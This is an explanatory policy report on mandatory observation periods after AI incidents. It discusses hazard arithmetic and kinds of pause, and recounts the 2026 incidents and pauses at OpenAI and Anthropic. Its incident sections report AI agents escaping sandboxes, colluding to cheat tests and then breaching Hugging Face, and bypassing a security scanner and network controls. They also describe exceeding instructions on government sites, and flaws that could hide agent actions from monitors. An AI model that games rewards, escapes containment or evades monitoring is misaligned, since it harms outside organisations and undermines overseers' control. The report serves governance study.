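# Mandatory observation periods after AI incidents and capability jumps

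## What a mandatory observation period is

A mandatory observation period is a set time, lasting weeks or months, after an AI system fails badly or suddenly becomes more capable. During this period, people monitor and study the system, and nobody may expand its deployment. Expanding deployment means giving the system more users, more autonomy, more access or higher-stakes tasks than it had when the event occurred. As of late 2026, no AI law in force appears to require such a period after an incident. The closest existing proposals concern newly trained models.

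A rule requiring an observation period has five parts. The trigger is the event that starts the period, which may be a serious incident or a capability jump. A serious incident is a failure or misuse that causes, or nearly causes, harm above a severity level stated in the rule. A capability jump is a gain in ability larger or faster than a stated threshold. The scope is the set of activities prohibited during the period. The length is the number of days it lasts. The duties are the monitoring, testing and reporting required during the period, and who must do them. The exit condition is what ends the period, which can be a date, a finding, an official's decision or a combination.

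An observation period without a set length is an open-ended suspension, and one without duties is only a delay. Such gaps are common in incident-reporting law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) splits a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence. Half of the jurisdictions in its sample have no such duty, and the others have incomplete ones. For instance, the European Union requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days.

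The definition of a serious incident should include near misses because developers often see a danger without ever seeing the resulting harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where any harm happens outside the developer's systems. Yet most reporting triggers in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, apply only after harm has occurred. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

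*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the closest published breakdown of a fixed wait, although the wait is triggered by a new model and doesn't require an incident. It proposes that a developer may not use a new model inside the company, except for safety testing, until X days after filing a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. X would begin at 10 and might rise to 90. The post treats the length of the wait, the activity it blocks and the moment the clock starts as separate settings. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

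### A 90-day rule at work

Suppose 200 firms use an AI agent, a system that carries out chains of tasks using a firm's own software and passwords. Its developer plans to introduce it at a group of hospitals in April. On 1 March, the agent deletes a freight company's dispatch records while clearing out a database, and lorries stand still for two days. The loss exceeds the severity level in the rule, so a 90-day observation period begins and runs until 30 May.

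The hospital rollout stops, and the developer may not sign up a 201st firm. If the agent only drafted payments on 1 March, no firm may now let it send them. A firm whose staff approved each database change on that date must keep that approval step. If the rule covers internal deployment as well as customers, the developer also may not expand its own use of the agent, such as for research or writing code.

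During the observation period, the 200 firms keep using the agent at its 1 March level, including the freight company if it still wants to, while engineers look for the fault. The hospitals can negotiate contracts, train staff and test the agent on dummy records, as long as no patient's care depends on it. The rule needs a separate provision for repairs, because a patched agent is strictly speaking a new system. A sensible provision would let the developer install a version that does less, or does the same things more safely, without counting the change as an expansion.

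Halting the harmful run takes hours and happens before the observation period begins. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Reviewing everything else the agent did takes much longer. The same paper supposes an incident that produces 5,000 flags and a staff that can review about 50 agent runs a week. Clearing that backlog would take 100 weeks, and in a 90-day period the staff would review about 640 flags, or 13 percent.

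So the duties have to specify who watches, and with how many people. In the example, the developer's staff read the flagged runs, and each of the 200 firms reports odd behaviour within a few days. An outside examiner with access to the logs checks both, since the developer has a hospital contract that depends on the result. Press coverage is too slow to replace this monitoring. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 self-driving-car incidents in a public database that draws on media reports, and found an average delay of 170 days before a report. At that pace, most of what went wrong in March would come to light after the hospitals had started.

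The exit condition determines when the hospitals may begin. If it is only a date, they may begin on the morning of 30 May, even if the examiner still cannot explain the deletion. If it also requires a finding, they must wait for that too.

### Hazard and exposure

Arguments about waiting rest on a small piece of probability. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a hazard of 0.01 a month and holds it for a year. Adding up the months gives the cumulative hazard, H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability that the event happens within the year is then

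1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. The figure is a little under 12 because a later month matters only if the earlier ones passed without the event. To come through the year unharmed, one must come through every short slice of it, and multiplying the chances for all the slices gives e^(−H). At small values the correction hardly shows. At large ones it dominates: an H of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. If the rate changes from month to month, H is still the sum of the monthly rates. Whether the rate does fall after an incident is a question of fact that the formula leaves open.

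Exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could occur, is a better measure than calendar time of how much chance a system has had to fail. It can be counted in runs, users or hours. Suppose the examiner receives two reports of trouble in March and six in April. The agent may have become three times as dangerous per run, the firms may have run it three times as often, or their staff may have started to look harder. Abraham and colleagues name these three influences as the reason raw incident counts mislead. For self-driving cars, they could divide by the miles that companies drove in autonomous mode in California, but most AI products lack a comparable measure of use. A quiet period also proves little, since 57 percent of the 128 months in their record contained no incident.

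State hazard is the danger of keeping a system of a given capability in operation, and it builds up for as long as the system runs. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the word "risk" instead of "hazard". The forum's example of a state risk is an asteroid hitting the Earth, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk arises only when the transition begins, and prolonging the transition does not generally make it larger or smaller. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay gives researchers more time to make the step safe, but background state risks accumulate in the meantime.

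Gan applies this to AI development, where a pause stops step hazard while it lasts but state hazard continues. In the example, the 200 firms keep running the agent, so state hazard keeps building until 30 May. An observation period may not stop step hazard either. If the developer is training a stronger successor in the meantime, the step to that successor proceeds on schedule unless the rule covers it.

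### Freezing, restricting and withdrawing

The example above freezes use at its present scale. A regulator could instead reduce use below that scale or withdraw the system. People tend to call all three a pause, but they differ greatly in what people can learn from them.

As an invented example, suppose each of the 200 firms runs the agent 50 times a day, which makes 10,000 runs a day and 900,000 over the 90 days, and the fault occurs once in 300,000 runs on average. Under a freeze, the cumulative hazard H is 900,000 / 300,000 = 3, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once more is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent. If the regulator cuts use to 20 firms, the runs fall to 90,000, H falls to 0.3 and the chance falls to 26 percent. If the developer withdraws the agent, there are no runs, so H is zero and nobody will see the fault in the field, however long the period lasts.

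Those percentages measure both the chance of learning and the chance of harm. Under the freeze, the examiner can expect about three more incidents, each at a real firm. Under withdrawal, the firms are safe from the agent, but the pause gives the examiner no new field observations. On 30 May, the hospitals would then receive an agent whose latest record of real use is 90 days old.

Engineers can still study a withdrawn system by searching the old logs and replaying the freight company's task in a test environment. But *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that some risks exist only in settings less bounded than a test, such as bad interactions with other systems or misuse that no tester thought of. Stanford HAI's *Adverse event reporting for AI* goes further, arguing that the most serious risks of advanced AI often emerge only after deployment. If so, 90 days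 of laboratory testing are a weak substitute for the same period in the field. Withdrawal can still be the right choice where one more failure would be intolerable, but the case for release then has to rest on the tests, because the waiting period adds no experience of use.

Restriction is the most adjustable of these responses. O'Brien and colleagues list the tools: blocking particular users, capping the number of prompts or end users, filtering outputs, limiting autonomy or access to other software, and prohibiting high-stakes applications. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company reintroduces an hourly limit on prompts after criminals and political operatives misuse its model, exempts emergency services and the energy sector, and lifts the limit several months later. The same tools can enforce a freeze. Capping runs as well as the number of firms keeps use from growing during the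 freeze, when 200 firms that each doubled their use would otherwise produce 1.8 million runs in the 90 days.

### Neighbouring measures

Several other rules apply after an AI failure or delay a release. Small changes to the example show how they differ from an observation period.

An incident-reporting deadline only requires the developer to give the authorities information. The 72-hour deadline comes from the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, as described in *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. The developer files its report by 4 March, and the hospitals go live in April as planned. A report may lead an official to act, but the deadline itself doesn't delay deployment.

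A recall removes units already in use. The developer must take the agent away from all 200 firms on 1 March, so the April rollout cannot go ahead. Companies have done this voluntarily. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. A recall need not have an end date. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a California state report proposes an emergency halt that would also have no end date and that officials would lift once the imminent danger had passed.

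People most easily confuse an observation period with a pause that lasts until a fault is fixed. Suppose the engineers trace the deletion to a database permission that was too broad, correct it, and pass their tests on 12 March. The pause ends that day and the hospitals start in April, whereas under the 90-day rule they would wait until 30 May in case the permission was only part of the problem. If the engineers could not fix the fault until August, the pause would last until then, but a fixed interval with no other exit condition would end on 30 May, and the agent would be released with the fault still in it. Company safety policies tend to base release on evidence, though often loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether firms promise to pause development until their controls are sufficient. In one framework it found no clear commitment to this,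 only a promise that an internal body would judge the safety case before deployment.

A pre-release review doesn't depend on something having gone wrong. The developer gives the hospital version to an examiner in January, before it is used with any patient, and the review doesn't draw on the freight company's records. A time limit on such a review sets the longest the developer has to wait, whereas an observation period sets a minimum. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and the developer may ship if CAISI misses its deadline.

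Finally, under a general moratorium, the legislature forbids every company to build or deploy agents above a certain capability after 1 March, including rivals whose products have not deleted anything. The moratorium may be temporary or permanent. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. A general moratorium is also harder to end based on observation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement that restricts development while existing systems stay in use. It treats a lack of incidents as only weak evidence for relaxing the agreement, because a good record under the restrictions may be poor evidence of what would happen without them. It adds that someone who wanted the restrictions to last could cause incidents on purpose.

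## The AI incidents and voluntary pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems without permission, and both companies then paused some of their own work. No rule required these pauses or set their length. Anthropic also suspended its latest models in June, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes, but it did so under a government hold on Claude Fable 5. The voluntary pauses mostly affected training and testing, and products already on sale remained available.

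### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, when agents escaped their sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to contain them. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model it used only internally. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Dubach relays, the agents were active from 9 July, entered the production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

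Two employees of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. The break-in grew out of this effort to pass the test, but it was no less serious for Hugging Face.

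OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier warning signs. In May, agents used a shared internal service to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised that service and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warnings or failed to act on them.

Yet OpenAI did act on less serious events, saying in a July post that it had paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after the model worked around restrictions. In one case, IT Brief New Zealand reports, the model's reasoning included a statement that it was bypassing a security scanner. OpenAI turned the failures into tests and built monitoring that evaluates whole sessions instead of single actions.

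### OpenAI's summer pauses

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the suspended jobs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

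Outsiders learned that OpenAI's pause had lasted two weeks only after it was over. OpenAI's post doesn't give start or end dates. According to Fortune (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, as did other research and work on customer products.

OpenAI cites both the breach and a capability jump as reasons for slowing down. On 7 August, it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development because the framework required it, and told the US administration voluntarily. Because the breach and the capability jump came within weeks of each other, nobody outside the company can say how long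 it would have waited after the breach alone.

To fix the problems, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and tighter separation from the internet. Its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training runs and evaluations in which models used tools. The new system covers all of them for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

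OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 46 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the new safety and security requirements were by then in place and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It also cites test results to support releasing Astra. OpenAI had built a trap from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. These results are good evidence about behaviour in this particular trap, but OpenAI designed the trap after it knew what had gone wrong.

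OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run and 52 days after the end of the breach. A 90-day observation period starting on 13 July would have lasted until 11 October. It would have delayed Astra if it had frozen all of OpenAI's new deployments, but not if it had frozen only the models involved in the breach.

### The September incident and the wider pause

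On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. In this incident, mentioned earlier, the monitor raised an alert promptly, but the run continued for hours. The automatic stop had failed, and staff were confused about whether the run should already have ended, so they had to shut it down by hand, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

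OpenAI abandoned that training run for good. On 25 September, it announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The pause applied only to internal research. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept running. OpenAI rated the incident as less severe than the earlier ones.

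News reports connected the pause to a different set of events. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. One group of agents found access keys for government data but collected only public information. In its own report, OpenAI links the pause to 20 September. The company also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

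A few days later, OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI withdrew the model because the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Internal tests prompted the decision, not outside harm, so it was closer to an ordinary pre-release review than to a response to an incident.

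### How the September pause ended

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which is correct only if counted from 20 September, when staff stopped the affected run. The interval was six days if counted from the announcement of the wider pause. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

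During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before restarting, and it now gives models in training no internet access. OpenAI said it had found no easy way out that agents could also hide from its monitors.

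There is less confirmation from outside the company. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

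By 10 November, OpenAI had also addressed the failed automatic stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system from which every research job must get permission before a model may generate output. Once someone decides to halt a job, the model stops within 35 seconds. If the control system fails, it blocks all requests until it works again. That safeguard already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

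Releases soon picked up again. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 25 days after OpenAI explained the September pause. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common limit on model capability until they can monitor the models better. Two days later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic employees that some unreleased models had become harder to control and that colleagues were debating whether to keep them inside the laboratories. Neither company had announced a general halt.

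### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's incidents took place in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner hosted. The partner's environment was misconfigured, and Claude models that should have been confined to an exercise reached real systems on the internet. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. On 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, it disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case the model recognised that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack.

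The day after OpenAI announced its August measures, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own work. Reuters reported that the company had stopped external cyber evaluations of pre-release models for "several weeks" and internal ones briefly, and had resumed the external tests with new safeguards. Anthropic had also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks.

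Most of that training had restarted by the end of August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some high-risk environments had to wait for human review, and others for a better version of the classifier, a program that screens the model's behaviour. Anthropic had adapted the existing classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Restarting in stages, rather than on a single date, let safer work go ahead while the doubtful environments stayed shut.

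In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The researchers had deliberately given it network access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and they found no resulting harm. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests that look for such misalignment directly, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, but says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release.

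Anthropic's latest pause is the only one that the company announced, with a minimum length, while it was still under way. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei said that pre-training of the next flagship model would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough by January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

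### The pauses side by side

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who decided | Stated exit condition | Later incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deployment-focused training | Hugging Face breach; signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks | OpenAI | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | 20 September |
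| OpenAI: largest run | The same two events | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | As above | Until 28 August | OpenAI | New security requirements met and more evidence of alignment | 20 September, 23 days after the restart |
| OpenAI: wider pause | Incident of 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | ChatGPT and the public programming interface | 11 days by OpenAI's count, to 1 October | OpenAI | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | None found in coverage to early December |
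| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Weak results in internal tests | Public release | Access to earlier models | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | OpenAI | The company's own safety criteria | None found in coverage to early December |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations | Three incidents in external tests | External tests of pre-release models; internal tests briefly | Other development | From 23 July for several weeks | Anthropic | New safeguards in place | Mythos 5 case reported by the UK institute in August |
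| Anthropic: training environments | The same three incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Lower-risk training | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Anthropic | Manual review or a better classifier | Mythos 5 case reported by the UK institute in August |
| Anthropic: pre-training | No incident; a higher safety standard for the next model | Pre-training of the next flagship | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic | Enough progress on security | Pause still running in early December |

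Almost every pause in the table is a case of release on evidence, and the company that wanted to resume judged the evidence itself. Only the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra directly held back a public release. An observation period restricts deployment, so it would not have stopped the September training run unless it also covered a developer's work on unreleased models.

### Were the waits too short?

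OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and had a new incident 23 days later, on 20 September. A 90-day pause on training from 13 July would have kept the September run from operating that day. But when training resumed on 11 October, the gap in the network controls would still have been there unless somebody had found it in the meantime. It is also unclear whether the run that failed was the one OpenAI had restarted on 28 August.

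The 23 days before the first incident after the restart provide little information about the underlying incident rate. If incidents after the restart occur at a constant average rate, a first incident on day 23 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an average interval of anywhere from about 6 days to about two and a half years. Properly comparing incident rates before and after the pause would also require a measure of exposure, such as the number of agent runs in each period.

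Some of the apparent recurrence could be a result of better detection. The July agents were at large for days, whereas OpenAI's expanded monitoring caught the September agent within 15 minutes. An escape that small might have gone unnoticed in June. The long list of organisations OpenAI has since notified also suggests that it had missed a good deal before.

The two incidents had similar causes in broad terms, but not necessarily in detail. In both, agents that could not complete a narrow task by permitted means bypassed the restrictions. OpenAI treats such behaviour as misalignment. Anthropic blamed its own incidents on similar behaviour and a failure of operational security, in a statement quoted by eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies have also pointed to their reinforcement learning environments,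 where a model can learn that cheating earns the reward.

The technical failures differed. In July, many agents exploited a previously unknown flaw during a hacking test with reduced safeguards, while in September one agent used a configuration error during a search exercise. OpenAI says its reward signal was already penalising the September behaviour correctly, which counts against the simplest explanation, that training rewarded the model for breaking out. The penalty may have come too late or been too weak, or the behaviour may have come from another part of training.

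The published reports cannot establish why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of causes would require outside researchers to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also retrain models with parts of that data removed to see whether the behaviour disappears. Six days in OpenAI's offices were enough to reconstruct what the agents did in July, but not to complete such an investigation.

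The case against the standard OpenAI used to let training go ahead is firmer. OpenAI's written argument that the September run was safe (its safety case) assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption was false, even though OpenAI had spent part of the summer hardening and red-teaming its research environments. The September pause lasted 11 days, much less than the hold on the largest run, but the agents OpenAI used to attack its own defences in that time found several ways out. More time in August would have helped only if OpenAI had used it for a similar search.

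## Which AI proposals and laws contain a waiting interval

No AI law in force is known to make a developer wait a fixed time after an incident before expanding deployment. Laws that deal with AI incidents set deadlines for reporting them, but a developer may keep selling the system and sign up new customers while it prepares the report. Researchers and policy groups have proposed fixed waiting periods that begin when a model finishes training or on a set calendar date. Published proposals for a wait after an incident seem to leave its length open.

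Such a rule could exist under a name that is hard to search for. AI policy writers also use "cooling-off period", which sounds like a pause after an accident, for people changing jobs. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, which proposes yearly limits on model size, uses the term for the time a regulator's staff must wait before working in the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology uses it in much the same sense when it discusses hiring from AI companies.

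### Reporting deadlines in Europe

The EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or biometrics. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or one class of incident that the Act treats as most urgent. The provider must report sooner if it has established that the system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

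The days are counted from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so the count does not start if nobody notices. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, after reviewing old test runs, that one of its models had entered an outside system in April. A deadline of this kind would have started months after the incident, as would an observation period that also began when the provider became aware.

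Suppose the agent that deleted the freight company's records counted as high-risk. Its developer learns of the deletion on 1 March and must report it by 16 March. The authority then has seven days, until 23 March at the latest, to take "appropriate measures". It might order a halt under its general powers over unsafe products, but Article 73 doesn't impose one. If the authority orders nothing, the agent goes live in the hospitals in April as planned, because both time limits are deadlines for acting and neither delays deployment.

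One provision in the article does impose a pause. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But to preserve evidence, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities. This pause has no set length, and the provider can end it by notifying the authorities, without needing their consent. The provision also doesn't restrict sales. In the example, the developer could sign up another firm while still barred from retraining the agent to test a theory about the deletion.

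It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the postponement covers most of the obligations in Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. According to a Future of Privacy Forum timeline, FPF (2026), the Omnibus kept the Act's general start date except for provisions with their own dates. On that reading, Article 73 already applies, but the systems it covers need not meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear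 whether any of their providers must report incidents before then.

Different rules apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies choose to sign, sets specific deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory reports an incident within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. If the freight agent's engineers finish their repair on 12 March, the final report is due by 11 May. The expansion to hospitals would have started in April, so the authorities could receive the developer's full account of the cause too late for it to inform that expansion.

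Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, providers must promptly remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report to the authorities. The summary includes no waiting interval before the service may expand again.

### Reporting and informal holds in the United States

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier models, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that reporting deadlines differ, with a 72-hour limit under RAISE and tiered schedules elsewhere.

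*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* classifies SB 53 as a pure disclosure regime and points out that neither SB 53 nor RAISE gives anyone the power to block a model. A developer that has filed its incident report can therefore expand the same system the same day, unless another law or its own policy prevents it.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with a 72-hour deadline, would widen what developers report without changing this. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of its four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control. The post takes loss of control to include any escape from a test sandbox. If that is right, OpenAI would have had until 23 September to report the escape of 20 September, two days before it announced its September pause.

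The federal government holds back models without a published rule. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". One federal intervention was the hold on Claude Fable 5 in June. A hold like this can end within a day or last more than 90 days, and developers can't work towards meeting criteria they don't know.

### Proposals that begin with an incident

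In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a moratorium on redeployment as one response to a release that goes wrong. The company takes the model off the market and doesn't bring it back until it passes an independent review. They recommend extensive testing before redeployment, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, and "an extremely high bar" for a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If no reliable repair exists, the company retires the model. The review has no minimum length, so the model could in principle return within days.

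They give the example of COVID-19 vaccine trials, which companies paused when a participant fell ill. The trial's investigator reports the illness to the company, which informs the regulator and an independent safety board. If the board or the company finds the event worrying, the trial stops. The board then investigates and recommends restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing. Regulators can accept the recommendation or ask for more information. This can be slow because several regulators may be involved, and one AstraZeneca trial could resume only after regulators in five countries had agreed. The process separates the person who reports the event from the body that judges it, which the voluntary AI pauses of 2026 mostly did not do, but it doesn't set a fixed number of days either.

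One of their hypothetical AI cases extends the pause to other companies. A week after a model goes on sale, it begins at 1 a.m. to give answers unrelated to users' questions. A user has asked one copy to develop a universal antiviral, and that copy has hijacked requests meant for other copies to use their computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once users mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m., staff have concluded that somebody hacked the system, and the head of the security team shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

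The company later finds that the model itself was responsible. It cancels planned fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and doesn't bring back its earlier models until it knows whether they could do the same. It also pushes the other developers to agree to a common freeze. Under the freeze, developers may not give internet access to existing models trained with more than 70 percent of the computing power used to train the failed model, or release new models above that threshold. The freeze lasts until an evaluation for this kind of behaviour can be designed, which all the developers help fund.

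This pause is broad, with a clear trigger and a measurable scope, but its end condition is weak. As written, the freeze would end once a suitable test existed, whether or not any model had passed it. It also depends on competitors agreeing to stop because of a fault in someone else's product. For instance, OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026, over a month before its separate September pause, that it had paused training after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's first position was that its own guardrails made such a step unnecessary.

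Company policies have a similar structure, but each covers only the company's own work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early survey of three developers, found that their policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were not good enough for the risk. The halt would last as long as the safeguards fell short. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause in those circumstances, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, in company profiles with entries up to October 2025, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It did find that some companies had prepared to reverse a release quickly, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, which said it could return users worldwide to an earlier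 model within 12 hours.

### Proposals with a set length

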